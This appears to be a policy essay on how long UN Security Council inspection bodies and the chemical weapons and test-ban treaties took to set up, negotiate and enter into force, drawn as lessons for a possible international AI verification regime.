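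UNMOVIC also prepared during the 53 days before the vote. It settled most practical arrangements with Iraq at talks in Vienna, and Cyprus agreed to host a field office. The Council then wrote the conclusions from Vienna into Resolution 1441 and made them binding, so Iraq could not renegotiate them. The first inspection began 72 days after Iraq's consent, about as long as UNSCOM took.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for less than four months. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and left shortly before the American-led invasion, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). On 17 March 2003, Blix submitted the full work programme that Resolution 1284 required. UNMOVIC's chronology says the inspectors withdrew the next day, but its acting chairman later said they withdrew the same day.

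### Investigators for Syria and Iraq

The Joint Investigative Mechanism's job was to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, which was narrower than UNMOVIC's job. The OPCW already had a fact-finding mission there, but the mission's mandate did not include assigning responsibility, as the UN Security Council (2015) noted in Resolution 2235.

The United States and Russia negotiated most of the text, according to the Associated Press' *UN unanimously approves resolution on Syria weapons* (2015). The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UNSC Passes Historic Resolution but Overlooks Justice* reports that the talks took several months. That fits the five months between the Council's condemnation of chlorine attacks and its unanimous vote on 7 August 2015, which followed the two countries' agreement.

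The chemical weapons investigation began full operations 98 days after the Council created it. Settling its terms of reference, which set out its tasks and methods, took the first 34 days. CRIN's *Security Council Approves Probe into Those Responsible for Using Chemical Weapons* (2015) records that the Secretary-General had 20 days to make recommendations and the Council five days to respond. He sent his recommendations on the twentieth day, 27 August. The Council approved them on 10 September, nine days late, and only after he had sent a second letter.

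The Secretary-General appointed the three-member leadership panel two weeks later, on 24 September, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 November 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015). Setting up the organisation took another 50 days, with full operations starting on 13 November, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's letter announcing that the Joint UN-OPCW Investigative Mechanism (Syria chemical weapons)* (2015). In an initial phase that lasted until February 2016, the investigators reviewed the fact-finding mission's cases and settled their methods, according to the United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its First Report to Security Council* (2016). They first named those responsible for particular attacks in August 2016, a year after the vote.

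Iraq itself asked for UNITAD, the UN team that collected evidence of crimes by the Islamic State group in the country. It wrote to the Council in August 2017, Britain drafted Resolution 2379, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 21 September. No Council member supported the Islamic State. The team still took 333 days to begin work, more than three times as long as the Syria mechanism.

The terms of reference took the longest. Resolution 2379 allowed 60 days for drafting them and required that they be acceptable to Iraq. The Council approved them on 13 February 2018, 145 days after adopting the resolution. Iraq intended to use the evidence in its own courts, which can impose the death penalty, and the UN is reluctant to supply evidence that might lead to an execution. Finding a head for the team took about another fifteen weeks. The Secretary-General chose Karim Khan, a British barrister,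 at the end of May. Assembling staff and preparing to deploy took most of the summer.

Khan's team began work on 20 August 2018. Its first exhumation was in March 2019, almost eighteen months after the vote, at a mass grave in the Yazidi village of Kocho. The regular UN budget covered the team's core costs, so unlike UNSCOM, it did not depend on donations.

Host consent probably explains much of the difference between the two bodies. Resolution 2235 recalled an earlier decision that all parties in Syria must cooperate with the UN and the OPCW, so the Secretary-General did not need Syria's agreement to each clause. A government that invites investigators can set conditions, so satisfying it can take longer than satisfying one that the Council has already ordered to cooperate. The Syria mechanism also inherited cases that OPCW investigators had already examined, whereas UNITAD started with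 many unexamined graves and had to work beside Iraqi judges.

In all three cases, the resolution created a body whose plans then needed the Council's approval. Resolution 687 did this too, but UNSCOM did not wait for approval. The later bodies mostly finished one step before starting the next. That was sensible where the Council distrusted the result, but it gave every permanent member another chance to cause delay after the vote.

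### Obligations for every state, without inspectors

The Council made its fastest major decision of this kind seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it unanimously passed Resolution 1373. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. A treaty imposing similar duties on financing was already open for signature, but too few states had ratified it for it to enter into force. The Council made parts of that treaty's content binding at once.

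The Counter-Terrorism Committee, which oversees the resolution, first met within about a week of the vote. It could start so quickly because its members were the fifteen states already on the Council, and its main task was to read states' reports on what they had done. States had 90 days to submit these reports. The committee questioned them in writing and arranged help for governments that lacked the necessary laws or staff.

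The Counter-Terrorism Committee had no right to enter any country's territory. In March 2004 the Council gave it a professional staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, which can visit a country to see how it applies the resolution that created the committee, but only if the government agrees. The first visit, to Morocco, took place in March 2005, about three and a half years after the Council voted for that resolution. The visitors had far weaker powers than UNSCOM's inspectors.

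Resolution 1540 followed a similar pattern more slowly. It requires every state to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. President Bush proposed it to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously seven months later, on 28 April 2004. The permanent members spent most of that time negotiating among themselves before giving the elected members a draft in March. China objected to language about intercepting ships, and the drafters removed it.

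States had six months to send the 1540 Committee a first report. By April 2006, a year and a half after the deadline, 129 had done so and 62 had not. The committee could ask again or offer assistance, but it could not send anyone to check whether states were complying. The Council can therefore pass a binding rule in weeks or months, but an outside body may need longer to be able to tell whether states are obeying it.

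The lack of inspection rights also helps to explain why these resolutions passed. Both applied to all states, including the permanent members, but a committee that reads reports places little burden on them. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had intrusive powers, but only over Iraq, which is not a permanent member. The Council has never given inspectors compulsory access to all states, which an AI inspectorate covering the leading developers' home countries would need.

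### How agreement affects the timetable

Agreement among the permanent members explains the time from trigger to vote fairly well. The Council voted 17 days after the September 2001 attacks, when the members were united, but took a year to create UNMOVIC, over which they were divided. The time for Resolution 2235 fell between these two, as Russia and the United States bargained for months before they agreed.

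Council agreement explains less about how quickly a body starts work after the vote. The Council was unanimous on both UNITAD, which took eleven months to begin work, and Resolution 1441, after which inspectors reached a site in under three weeks. The bodies in the table also had different jobs, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of staffing, host consent and Council unity. The cases do support the conclusion that a quick vote requires unity, and that quick work on the ground also requires trained people and a host that has either agreed or lost the means to refuse.

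UNSCOM had nearly all of this at once, so its ten weeks are closer to the best case for the Council route than to a typical one. It is more reasonable to expect a new body with investigators to start work between three months and a year after the vote, though the delay has no upper limit if the host refuses entry.

### Mandates that run out

A body may also need a Council vote to continue operating. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 2235 (2015)* (2015) records that the Council established the Syria mechanism for one year. The short mandate probably made it easier for Russia, Syria's ally, to vote in favour, because Russia could later end the mechanism by blocking an extension. The Council renewed the mandate for another year in November 2016.

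On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed the next renewal of the mandate. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia disputed their methods and vetoed an American draft on 16 November. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for an extension of only 30 days, and the mandate lapsed. The three vetoes came within 24 days, about a quarter of the time the mechanism had needed to become operational.

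The OPCW eventually took on the same task. Its member states voted in June 2018 to let it identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and its new investigation team began work about a year later. No state had a veto, so the vote passed despite Russia's opposition. Even though an established organisation took over, roughly nineteen months passed between one set of investigators and the next.

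The panel of experts on North Korea lasted longer but ended in much the same way. The Council created it in June 2009 to investigate breaches of its sanctions on the country's nuclear and missile programmes, and renewed it every year until 2024. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had to stop work on 30 April, after almost fifteen years.

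The sanctions themselves had no expiry date, so they stayed in force. Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on them as well, but the other members had refused. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A permanent member can therefore end a measure on its own only if the measure needs renewal, because it can veto the renewal.

UNMOVIC had no expiry date either, so it survived for more than four years after its last inspection. The Council closed it in June 2007. Russia abstained on the grounds that UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq's file was complete. Leaving out an expiry date protects an inspectorate from a later veto, but it may lengthen negotiations, because a hesitant permanent member would be agreeing to a body it could not end alone.

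Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea in October 2024, more than five months after the UN panel stopped work. The team does not need the Council to renew it, but Russia and China are not members, and no resolution obliges other states to cooperate with it.

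## What took the time in negotiating the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

A treaty organisation can inspect the permanent members' own territory, and no single state can close it with a veto, but states first have to agree on a text. For the CWC this took almost twelve and a half years, from 17 March 1980, when the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons, to 3 September 1992. The same conference negotiated the CTBT in about two years and seven months. It worked by consensus both times, so the consensus rule cannot explain most of the difference.

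Chemical weapons had been on the agenda in Geneva since August 1968, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts the negotiations from then. In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Bernauer (1990) regards the 1970s as discussion to clarify the issues, because the delegations had no working group until 1980 and no joint draft until 1984. This makes 1980 a fairer starting date than 1968.

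The early discussions did lead to one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Western states wanted to ban biological weapons first, but the Soviet Union and its allies opposed this until March 1971. After they gave way, the negotiators quickly agreed on a text, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It does not provide for inspections. The United States and Britain argued that biological weapons had little military value, so a state would gain little by cheating, but that a ban on chemical weapons would need inspectors. Bernauer is somewhat sceptical of this argument, because armed forces saw a use for chemical weapons and were reluctant to give them up.

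### Twelve and a half years by cause

Three turning points divide the chemical weapons talks into four periods. The causes of delay overlapped, so the table gives only the main ones.

| Period | Length | What mainly held up the text |
|---|---|---|
| March 1980 to April 1984 | 4 years 1 month | Poor relations between the superpowers; no joint draft |
| April 1984 to August 1987 | 3 years 4 months | Soviet refusal of compulsory inspections at undeclared sites |
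| August 1987 to May 1991 | 3 years 9 months | Inspection of private industry; American plans to keep some chemical weapons |
| May 1991 to September 1992 | 1 year 4 months | Limits on what inspectors could see; the final bargains |

The superpowers' disagreement over inspections thus accounts for most of the first seven years and five months, about three-fifths of the total.

The conference's calendar slowed the negotiations. According to Bernauer, it usually met for about six months a year, from February to April and from mid-June to about the end of August. The thirteen annual sessions from 1980 to 1992 therefore add up to roughly six and a half years of meetings. Delegates also consulted between sessions, at least by the late 1980s. In 1989 Britain proposed year-round talks on chemical weapons.

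### Waiting for Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union began their own talks on chemical weapons in 1976. They agreed that a treaty should ban all chemical weapons at once, but did not agree on how to check compliance. Western governments wanted compulsory visits by international inspectors, while the Soviet bloc wanted states mainly to police themselves and to be free to refuse a visit. The two countries broke off their talks in 1980, the year the working group in Geneva started.

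In its first years the group drew up lists of what a treaty should contain, with 18 elements in 1981 and 24 in 1982. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspections to verify the destruction of stockpiles, and in February 1984 it agreed that inspectors could be present continuously during the destruction. It still did not accept compulsory inspections of sites that a state had not declared.

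On 18 April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a complete draft of the chemical weapons treaty. Under it, a state could request an inspection of another's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. Private property had more protection, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The difference put countries with little private industry at a disadvantage, so in 1986 the United States extended the inspection rule to private plants that supplied the government. The Soviet Union wanted it to cover every private plant.

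Washington probably did not expect anyone to accept the offer. Dorn (1994), a campaigner who followed the negotiations, said in a talk titled *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that a Soviet refusal was reasonably certain in 1984. Moscow dismissed the draft immediately, according to a chronology of the talks by the Federation of American Scientists.

The draft still saved time later, because the conference adopted its structure. From 1984 the negotiators updated a "rolling text" of twenty articles every year. They put disputed wording in brackets and objections in footnotes, and left agreed wording unmarked. This let them keep what they had settled while the main dispute continued.

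Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union began to improve with their summit in November 1985, and the two countries resumed bilateral talks in 1986. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister told the conference that his country accepted compulsory "challenge inspections", which one state can demand at a suspected site in another, with no right of refusal. By the end of that year the negotiators had largely settled the scope of the treaty, what states would have to declare and how to verify that weapons were destroyed. The earlier delay on these points was probably political, since no technical discovery in 1987 explains the progress.

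### Undeclared sites and private factories

The negotiators needed another five years after the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987, partly because Moscow's earlier refusal had hidden other countries' doubts. Bernauer points out that many states had not needed to say what they thought of these inspections before then. Afterwards it became clear that China and several non-aligned countries also had concerns.

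Dorn says that the United States also backed away from its own proposal in August 1991, because the American military turned out to be unwilling to accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" once the Soviet Union had agreed to them. Canada protested, and the United States partly returned to its original position. The eventual compromise was "managed access", under which a state must admit inspectors to a site but can limit what they see there. A state can take up to five days to let inspectors into the site, compared with the 48 hours' notice in the 1984 draft. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996) describes the challenge procedures as the most sensitive and difficult to develop.

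Private industry was another problem, because some chemicals with ordinary commercial uses can also be ingredients of nerve agents. The Soviet bloc proposed banning all commercial production of one family of these compounds, but Western countries rejected this as too great an interference with legitimate business. In 1985 Sweden suggested sorting chemicals into three categories by risk, with different rules for each. The conference adopted the principle, but negotiators were still working on the lists and thresholds in 1992.

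Companies also feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Bernauer attributes part of the slowdown in the late 1980s to concerns about confidentiality, especially in Western countries. The negotiators responded in 1989 with a separate annex on protecting confidential information. That September, representatives of the world's chemical industry endorsed a ban at a conference in Canberra.

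In 1988 the delegations decided to test the draft procedures in their own countries. The United States held a trial inspection at a privately owned chemical plant on 21–23 February 1989. The aim was to develop a routine inspection that gave other states enough confidence without seriously disrupting the plant's work. The Soviet Union and many other countries held trials too, and the chemical weapons committee reviewed the results in 1989. It also produced the first version of an inspection protocol, which had grown to more than 30 pages by February 1990.

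Britain and others separately tested challenge inspections and found that they could easily go wrong. The Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, a quarterly on the treaty, reports that inspectors who were frustrated over access usually grew more suspicious and pressed harder for it. The remedy was "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a sample of places to enter instead of demanding to see everything.

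The trials caused little delay. The American one took three days, and governments ran the trials while the talks continued. In February 1992 Australia submitted a report on another trial, and that June Spain submitted one on a trial challenge inspection. Designing procedures that states and companies would accept took much longer than testing them.

### Washington's conditions

By the end of 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union were still the only countries that admitted to having chemical weapons, so a treaty without them would have meant little. The United States now wanted to keep about 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and it considered asking to go on producing the weapons for some time after the treaty entered into force. Other countries disliked both conditions.

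The second idea came from a delay in an American programme to produce new "binary" munitions, which keep two chemicals apart until use. Assembly had begun in December 1987, and a treaty that stopped production at once might have prevented the programme's completion. Washington dropped the idea of continued production in February 1990. Bernauer had warned that some countries might see any postponement of the treaty until the mid-1990s as a deliberate attempt to let the programme finish.

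On 1 June 1990 Bush, by then president, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a bilateral agreement, less than four months after their foreign ministers had set its framework. It required both countries to stop production when it entered into force, to start destroying most of their declared stocks by the end of 1992, and to hold no more than 5,000 tons of chemical agent each by 2002, with inspections during and after destruction. The agreement showed that the two main possessors were willing to disarm under inspection, but it left the American condition on the last 2 per cent unresolved.

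Bush gave up that condition on 13 May 1991. He committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. He also renounced their use in retaliation from that date, provided the Soviet Union joined too. This removed another old dispute. More than 40 states had reserved the right to retaliate when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. Bush also called for a target date and recommended that the conference stay in continuous session if necessary.

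SIPRI credits the Gulf War, when troops and civilians faced the threat of chemical attack, with making final agreement possible. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes the faster pace of the late 1980s to Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. That cannot fully explain the faster pace, since Iraq was already using chemical weapons on a significant scale in 1984, three years before the main breakthrough.

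### The chairman's text

On 21 January 1992 the conference instructed its chemical weapons committee to aim for final agreement that year. The committee held 32 meetings between then and 26 August under Adolf Ritter von Wagner, Germany's ambassador. In March, Australia presented a complete draft with compromises on the outstanding issues. On 18 May, von Wagner presented his own text, which combined the uncontroversial parts of the rolling text with proposed solutions to the rest.

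The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) describes how, on 9 June, von Wagner put an ambassador in charge of each group of disputed issues and named "main advocates" to argue the different positions. For challenge inspections, a British ambassador worked with the ambassadors of Pakistan and France. Von Wagner had a revised treaty ready thirteen days later. Governments studied it during the summer recess, and the United States accepted it on 23 July. Von Wagner offered further changes on 7 August and issued a third version on 10 August. By then, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, states had to accept or reject the text as a whole.

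This made it harder to use the consensus rule to delay. With a rolling text, a government could hold up a single clause by insisting on brackets around it. To stop von Wagner's text, it had to block the entire treaty openly. Several governments were unhappy with the text but let it through. Cuba said it had decided not to break the consensus, and another delegation refused to endorse the text but did not block it. Mexico complained that real negotiations had stopped with the second version and that the committee had then just waited to fit its timetable.

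Von Wagner also needed compromises, some of which postponed difficult issues. China and Pakistan, for example, had worried about intrusive inspections of their chemical industries. Under the final text, plants that could make the listed chemicals but do not are exempt from inspection until at least the fourth year after entry into force. The text also leaves the details of these inspections for the member states to decide later.

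The consensus rule had also caused smaller difficulties. An Arab member kept Israel out of the committee in 1989, and the United States refused for years to delete the words "except for its final drafting" from the committee's mandate. These disputes probably caused little delay, because the main questions were still open. The rule's larger effect was to let each of about 40 governments turn an objection into a delay.

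### How much was settled at the end

Negotiators had largely settled four of about twelve subjects by the end of 1989, according to a rough count from Bernauer's survey of the draft chemical weapons treaty. These were the scope of the ban, declarations, the destruction of weapons and their factories, and the structure of the new organisation. Negotiators had also agreed on the basic concepts for industry inspections and challenge inspections, but the rules for both were incomplete. The other six subjects were still open, including retaliation, help for states under chemical attack, trade in chemicals, responses to violations and the conditions for entry into force.

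Counted this way, the negotiators settled at least half of the treaty's subjects, and most of the hardest ones, in the last two years and eight months. The estimate is crude because some subjects needed far more text than others. Some of the settled parts were also open to change. In June 1992 von Wagner still had an ambassador negotiating Articles I and II, which contain the basic prohibitions and definitions.

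### The test ban in under three years

The CTBT negotiations lasted about as long as this final stretch of the chemical weapons talks. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly unanimously supported negotiating a treaty, and on 25 January 1994 the conference gave its test-ban committee a mandate. The first chairman tried and failed to finish before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April and May 1995, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The institute reports that in January 1996 the working draft still had 1,200 brackets around disputed language and punctuation.

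The negotiators then had a firm deadline. The 1995 conference had called for a test ban no later than 1996, and that December the General Assembly brought the deadline forward to September 1996, as the American delegate John Holum reminded the Conference on Disarmament (1996). Australia again presented a model treaty, on 29 February. Its representative said two years of work had brought the negotiators a good 90 per cent of the way, according to the United Nations' *Many Speakers Welcome Australia's Initiative To Help Conference Complete Negotiations on Treaty* (1996). The committee's chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, then wrote his own text, as von Wagner had done. He presented the final version on 14 August.

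The test-ban negotiators could also build on earlier work. A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried to negotiate a complete ban from 1977 to 1980. They failed, but they explored many of the choices that came up again in 1994.

Preparation for verification mattered more. In 1976 the Geneva conference set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could share seismic recordings to detect underground explosions. The group ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, during the treaty talks. When those talks began in January 1994, the group had already spent almost eighteen years on a central part of the monitoring system. The chemical weapons negotiators had to design most of their system during the talks. If the experts' eighteen years are added to the two years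 and seven months of negotiation, the test ban took longer than the chemical weapons treaty.

A test ban is also easier to verify in one respect. Instruments can detect a sizeable nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so inspectors do not need to routinely visit private factories. Negotiators still disagreed about which very small explosions to allow. The United States wanted to allow the equivalent of only four or five pounds of TNT, while Russia and France wanted 10 to 200 tons, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The United States and France both backed a complete ban in August 1995.

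The experts' preparation shortened the talks once the end of the Cold War had made agreement possible, but it could not have produced a treaty on its own. The talks of 1977 to 1980 had ended without one, and the experts then worked for more than a decade before governments were ready to negotiate again.

### How the text got past India

On 20 August 1996 India rejected Ramaker's draft of the test-ban treaty. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said the treaty would not stop the nuclear powers from improving their weapons or bring the elimination of nuclear weapons any closer (United Nations, 1996). Three days later all five nuclear powers backed the draft and indicated that further talks would not bring consensus nearer.

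India would not agree to the text or to sending the committee's report to New York, as a speaker explained at the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996). The conference therefore could not forward the treaty to the Assembly for adoption in the usual way.

Australia took the test-ban text to the General Assembly itself. It attached an identical copy to a letter to the Secretary-General and introduced a resolution, with 126 sponsors, for the Assembly to adopt the treaty and ask him to open it for signature. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so India could not block the resolution. Australia's UN ambassador, Richard Butler, said his government regretted having to do it this way (IPS, *Nuclear Test Ban Will Come Before United Nations*, 1996). The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September, 21 days after India had rejected it in Geneva.

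The Geneva conference required consensus, but states did not have to adopt a treaty there. Moving the test-ban text elsewhere worked because the text was finished and had the support of the nuclear powers and a large majority of states. It did not overcome India's opposition to joining, and the CTBT cannot enter into force without India's ratification. The same move would have achieved little for chemical weapons in 1985, when the superpowers still disagreed about inspections.

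### Political waiting or necessary work

The negotiating history supports two readings, which differ on how quickly a new treaty could be agreed. The first is that negotiators spent most of the years waiting for political conditions to change. The OPCW (2020) describes the talks as moving "in fits and starts" as those conditions changed. The negotiators made rapid progress after the Soviet concession of 1987 and finished within sixteen months of the American concession of 1991. The superpowers needed less than four months to turn a framework into their 1990 agreement. If so, a group of states that wanted a treaty from the start could presumably avoid most of the delay.

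On the other reading, negotiators used the time to develop inspection procedures that nobody could have written in 1980, when they did not yet have the Swedish categories, the results of trial inspections or managed access. States agreed quickly on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no such procedures. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of security agreements, notes that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the convention and that this went undetected under the treaty.

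The first reading fits the years before August 1987 better, although Sweden's proposal dates from that period. The second fits much of the five years afterwards, but American hesitation caused part of the delay then too. Those five years included long breaks between sessions, so a willing group meeting continuously might have done the same work in about three. That figure is a guess, but it is probably not too pessimistic, because the test-ban negotiators needed more than two and a half years even with a firm deadline and a well-developed monitoring system.

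It would also be a mistake to subtract all the time spent waiting for political will, because willingness to accept inspections depends partly on procedures. Governments and companies found it easier to accept inspections once they knew what inspectors would do and how the inspectors would protect secrets. A group willing in principle could still lose time if it had no tested methods to offer.

Wasil and colleagues list methods for verifying AI development and deployment among the problems researchers still had to solve in 2024. If those problems are still unsolved when talks open, negotiators would be closer to where the chemical weapons group was in 1980 than to where the test-ban committee was in 1994. Governments can start work on verification methods before they agree to negotiate, as the seismic experts did, and a state can hold a trial inspection on its own territory before there is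 a treaty.

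## Ratification and the clauses that decide when a treaty starts

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties each took a little under four years to reach 65 ratifications, but only the chemical weapons treaty is in force, because the two have different entry-into-force clauses.

### Any 65 states

Under Article XXI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty takes effect 180 days after the 65th state deposits its ratification, but "in no case earlier than two years after its opening for signature", according to the U.S. State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*. Depositing means handing the signed document to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official list. No particular states have to be among the 65. For a state that joins later, the convention takes effect on the thirtieth day after its deposit.

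The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and could not start until at least two years later. Because it also had to wait 180 days after the 65th ratification, starting on 13 January 1995 would have required 65 ratifications by mid-July 1994. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996), Hungary deposited the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the start for 29 April 1997. The 65 ratifications took 1,387 days and the 180-day wait brought the total to 1,567, so the two-year minimum did not delay the start.

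Governments ratified faster once they knew when the convention would start. It started with 87 members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification Timeline*, so 22 states joined during the final 180 days. That is about one every eight days, compared with one every three weeks before Hungary's deposit. Some of the 22 were probably about to ratify anyway, but the start date clearly mattered in the United States.

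### A date the Senate could not move

An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. President Bush signed the CWC on the day it opened for signature, and the Senate received it in November 1993. Senate committees held hearings through the spring and summer of 1994. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

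Helms wanted to reorganise the State Department. When his proposals made no progress in the autumn of 1995, he halted the committee's business, including its work on every treaty. He reopened the committee that December, after the Clinton administration agreed to cut foreign policy spending. The committee published its report on the CWC on 11 September 1996. The next day the administration decided against a vote, because the Republican presidential candidate, Bob Dole, and the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, opposed the treaty.

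Hungary ratified seven weeks later. After that, the Senate could keep the United States out of the convention but could not delay it. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes two officials who made this point within days. Nicholas Burns of the State Department said that prompt ratification would assure the United States a seat on the 41-member Executive Council overseeing the convention, and that a late joiner would have to accept decisions made without it. John Holum, who ran the government's arms control agency, warned that allies would have to restrict trade in chemicals with the United States if it stayed out, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

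In January 1997 Helms still wanted the Senate to deal with other matters first. On 17 April, twelve days before the convention was due to take effect, Lott and the Democratic leader agreed to hold a vote on 24 April. Dole announced his support on the 23rd, and Lott announced his on the day of the vote. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, with 67 needed, 41 months after receiving it.

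The date was one of several causes. The election was over, and Dole's change of position probably made it easier for other Republicans to vote in favour. But the party leaders scheduled the vote for just before the treaty took effect, and Helms had already shown that he could delay a treaty for years. The Senate seems unlikely to have voted that April without a deadline it could not move.

Russia missed the same deadline. Clinton and President Boris Yeltsin had promised in March to push for ratification before 29 April, but Russian politicians were worried about the cost of destroying a stockpile estimated at 40,000 tons. Russia ratified on 5 November 1997. The delay kept Russia out of the convention for about seven months but did not hold up any other country. If Article XXI had required both the United States and Russia to ratify, the convention would have started in May 1998 at the earliest,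 a year later than it did. It might well have taken longer, because neither government would have faced a fixed date.

### Forty-four named states

The test-ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Under its Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *CTBT At Fourteen*, 2010).

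By September 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, including 35 of the 44 states in Annex 2, according to the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) of the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (Persico, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, 2026), but it is not in Annex 2, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entering into force.

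The table shows how many Annex 2 states had ratified by each anniversary of the treaty's opening for signature. Most of the dates come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published by the Vienna commission preparing to set up the treaty's organisation.

| Anniversary | Annex 2 states that had ratified |
|---|---|
| 1st (1997) | 1 |
| 2nd (1998) | 10 |
| 3rd (1999) | 22 |
| 4th (2000) | 30 |
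| 5th (2001) | 31 |
| 10th (2006) | 34 |
| 20th (2016) | 36 |
| 30th (2026) | 35 |

Half the Annex 2 states ratified within three years, and more than two-thirds within four. Six more followed over the next eleven and a half years, ending with Indonesia in February 2012. None has ratified since.

The total fell in November 2023, when Russia withdrew the ratification it had given in June 2000. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains that Russia wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. Russia could withdraw its ratification easily because the treaty was not in force. If it had been, Russia would have had to leave formally under the treaty's withdrawal article. A long wait under a named-list clause therefore also gives governments time to change their minds.

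Article XIV provides for conferences on how to speed up ratification, and states held the fourteenth in September 2025. The measures in its draft declaration include regional seminars, a contact list of volunteer countries and a request for progress reports from the states that have not yet ratified, but they do not change which states must ratify.

### Why negotiators wanted the list

A nuclear power gains little from a test ban if its rivals can keep testing. Britain, China and Russia are usually reported to have insisted that the treaty should not start without India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes but had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A nuclear power may prefer a long delay to being bound by a ban that does not bind a rival.

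The reactor criterion brought in all three countries, along with the five recognised nuclear powers, without singling anyone out. Kommersant describes the 44 as states that have nuclear weapons or might be able to build them. The neutral rule was probably easier to accept than openly naming suspects, but it made the list much longer, bringing in countries such as Peru and Finland, which nobody expected to test a bomb. Colombia ratified only in 2008 and Indonesia in 2012, so the treaty could not have started before August 2012 even if every nuclear-armed state had ratified in the first year.

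Governments also left India on the list after it rejected the text in Geneva. Supporters may have hoped that international pressure would change India's position, but thirty years later it has not.

### The mathematics of the two clauses

Under a clause that requires any *k* ratifications, the countdown to entry into force starts when the *k*-th state ratifies, so slower states don't delay it. If the clause names the states that must ratify, the countdown starts only when the slowest of them has done so.

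Suppose that each state has the same probability *p* of ratifying within a given period, and that each decides independently. The probability that all *m* named states ratify is then *p*^*m*. With 44 states at 95 per cent each, this is 0.95^44, or about 10 per cent. On average only about two of the 44 would fail to ratify, but one is enough to stop the treaty from starting. The treaty would have an even chance of starting if each state were 98.4 per cent likely to ratify.

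For a clause that asks for any *k* of *n* states, the probability is the sum of the chances that exactly *k* ratify, exactly *k* + 1 ratify, and so on up to *n*:

P(at least *k* ratify) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *k* to *n*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* states out of *n*. If 130 states are each only 60 per cent likely to ratify and the threshold is 65, the expected number of ratifications is 78, with a standard deviation of between five and six. A total below 65 is therefore very unlikely.

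| Who has to ratify | Chance for each state | Chance that the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| 5 named states | 95% | 77% |
| 10 named states | 95% | 60% |
| 44 named states | 95% | 10% |
| Any 65 of 130 states | 60% | 99% |
| Any 65 of 130 states, 10 of which never ratify | 60% for the other 120 | 92% |

If the clause requires ratification by named states, the treaty cannot enter into force when one of them is certain to refuse. Under the count clause, which requires a set number of ratifications from any states, the chance of entry into force falls only from 99 to 92 per cent if ten of the 130 states are certain to refuse.

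The same effect appears in waiting times. If half of the remaining states ratified every three years, as the 44 did at first, the 65th of 130 states would ratify after about three years and the last of 44 after about nineteen, on average. One treaty would start about sixteen years before the other, even though states ratified both at the same rate.

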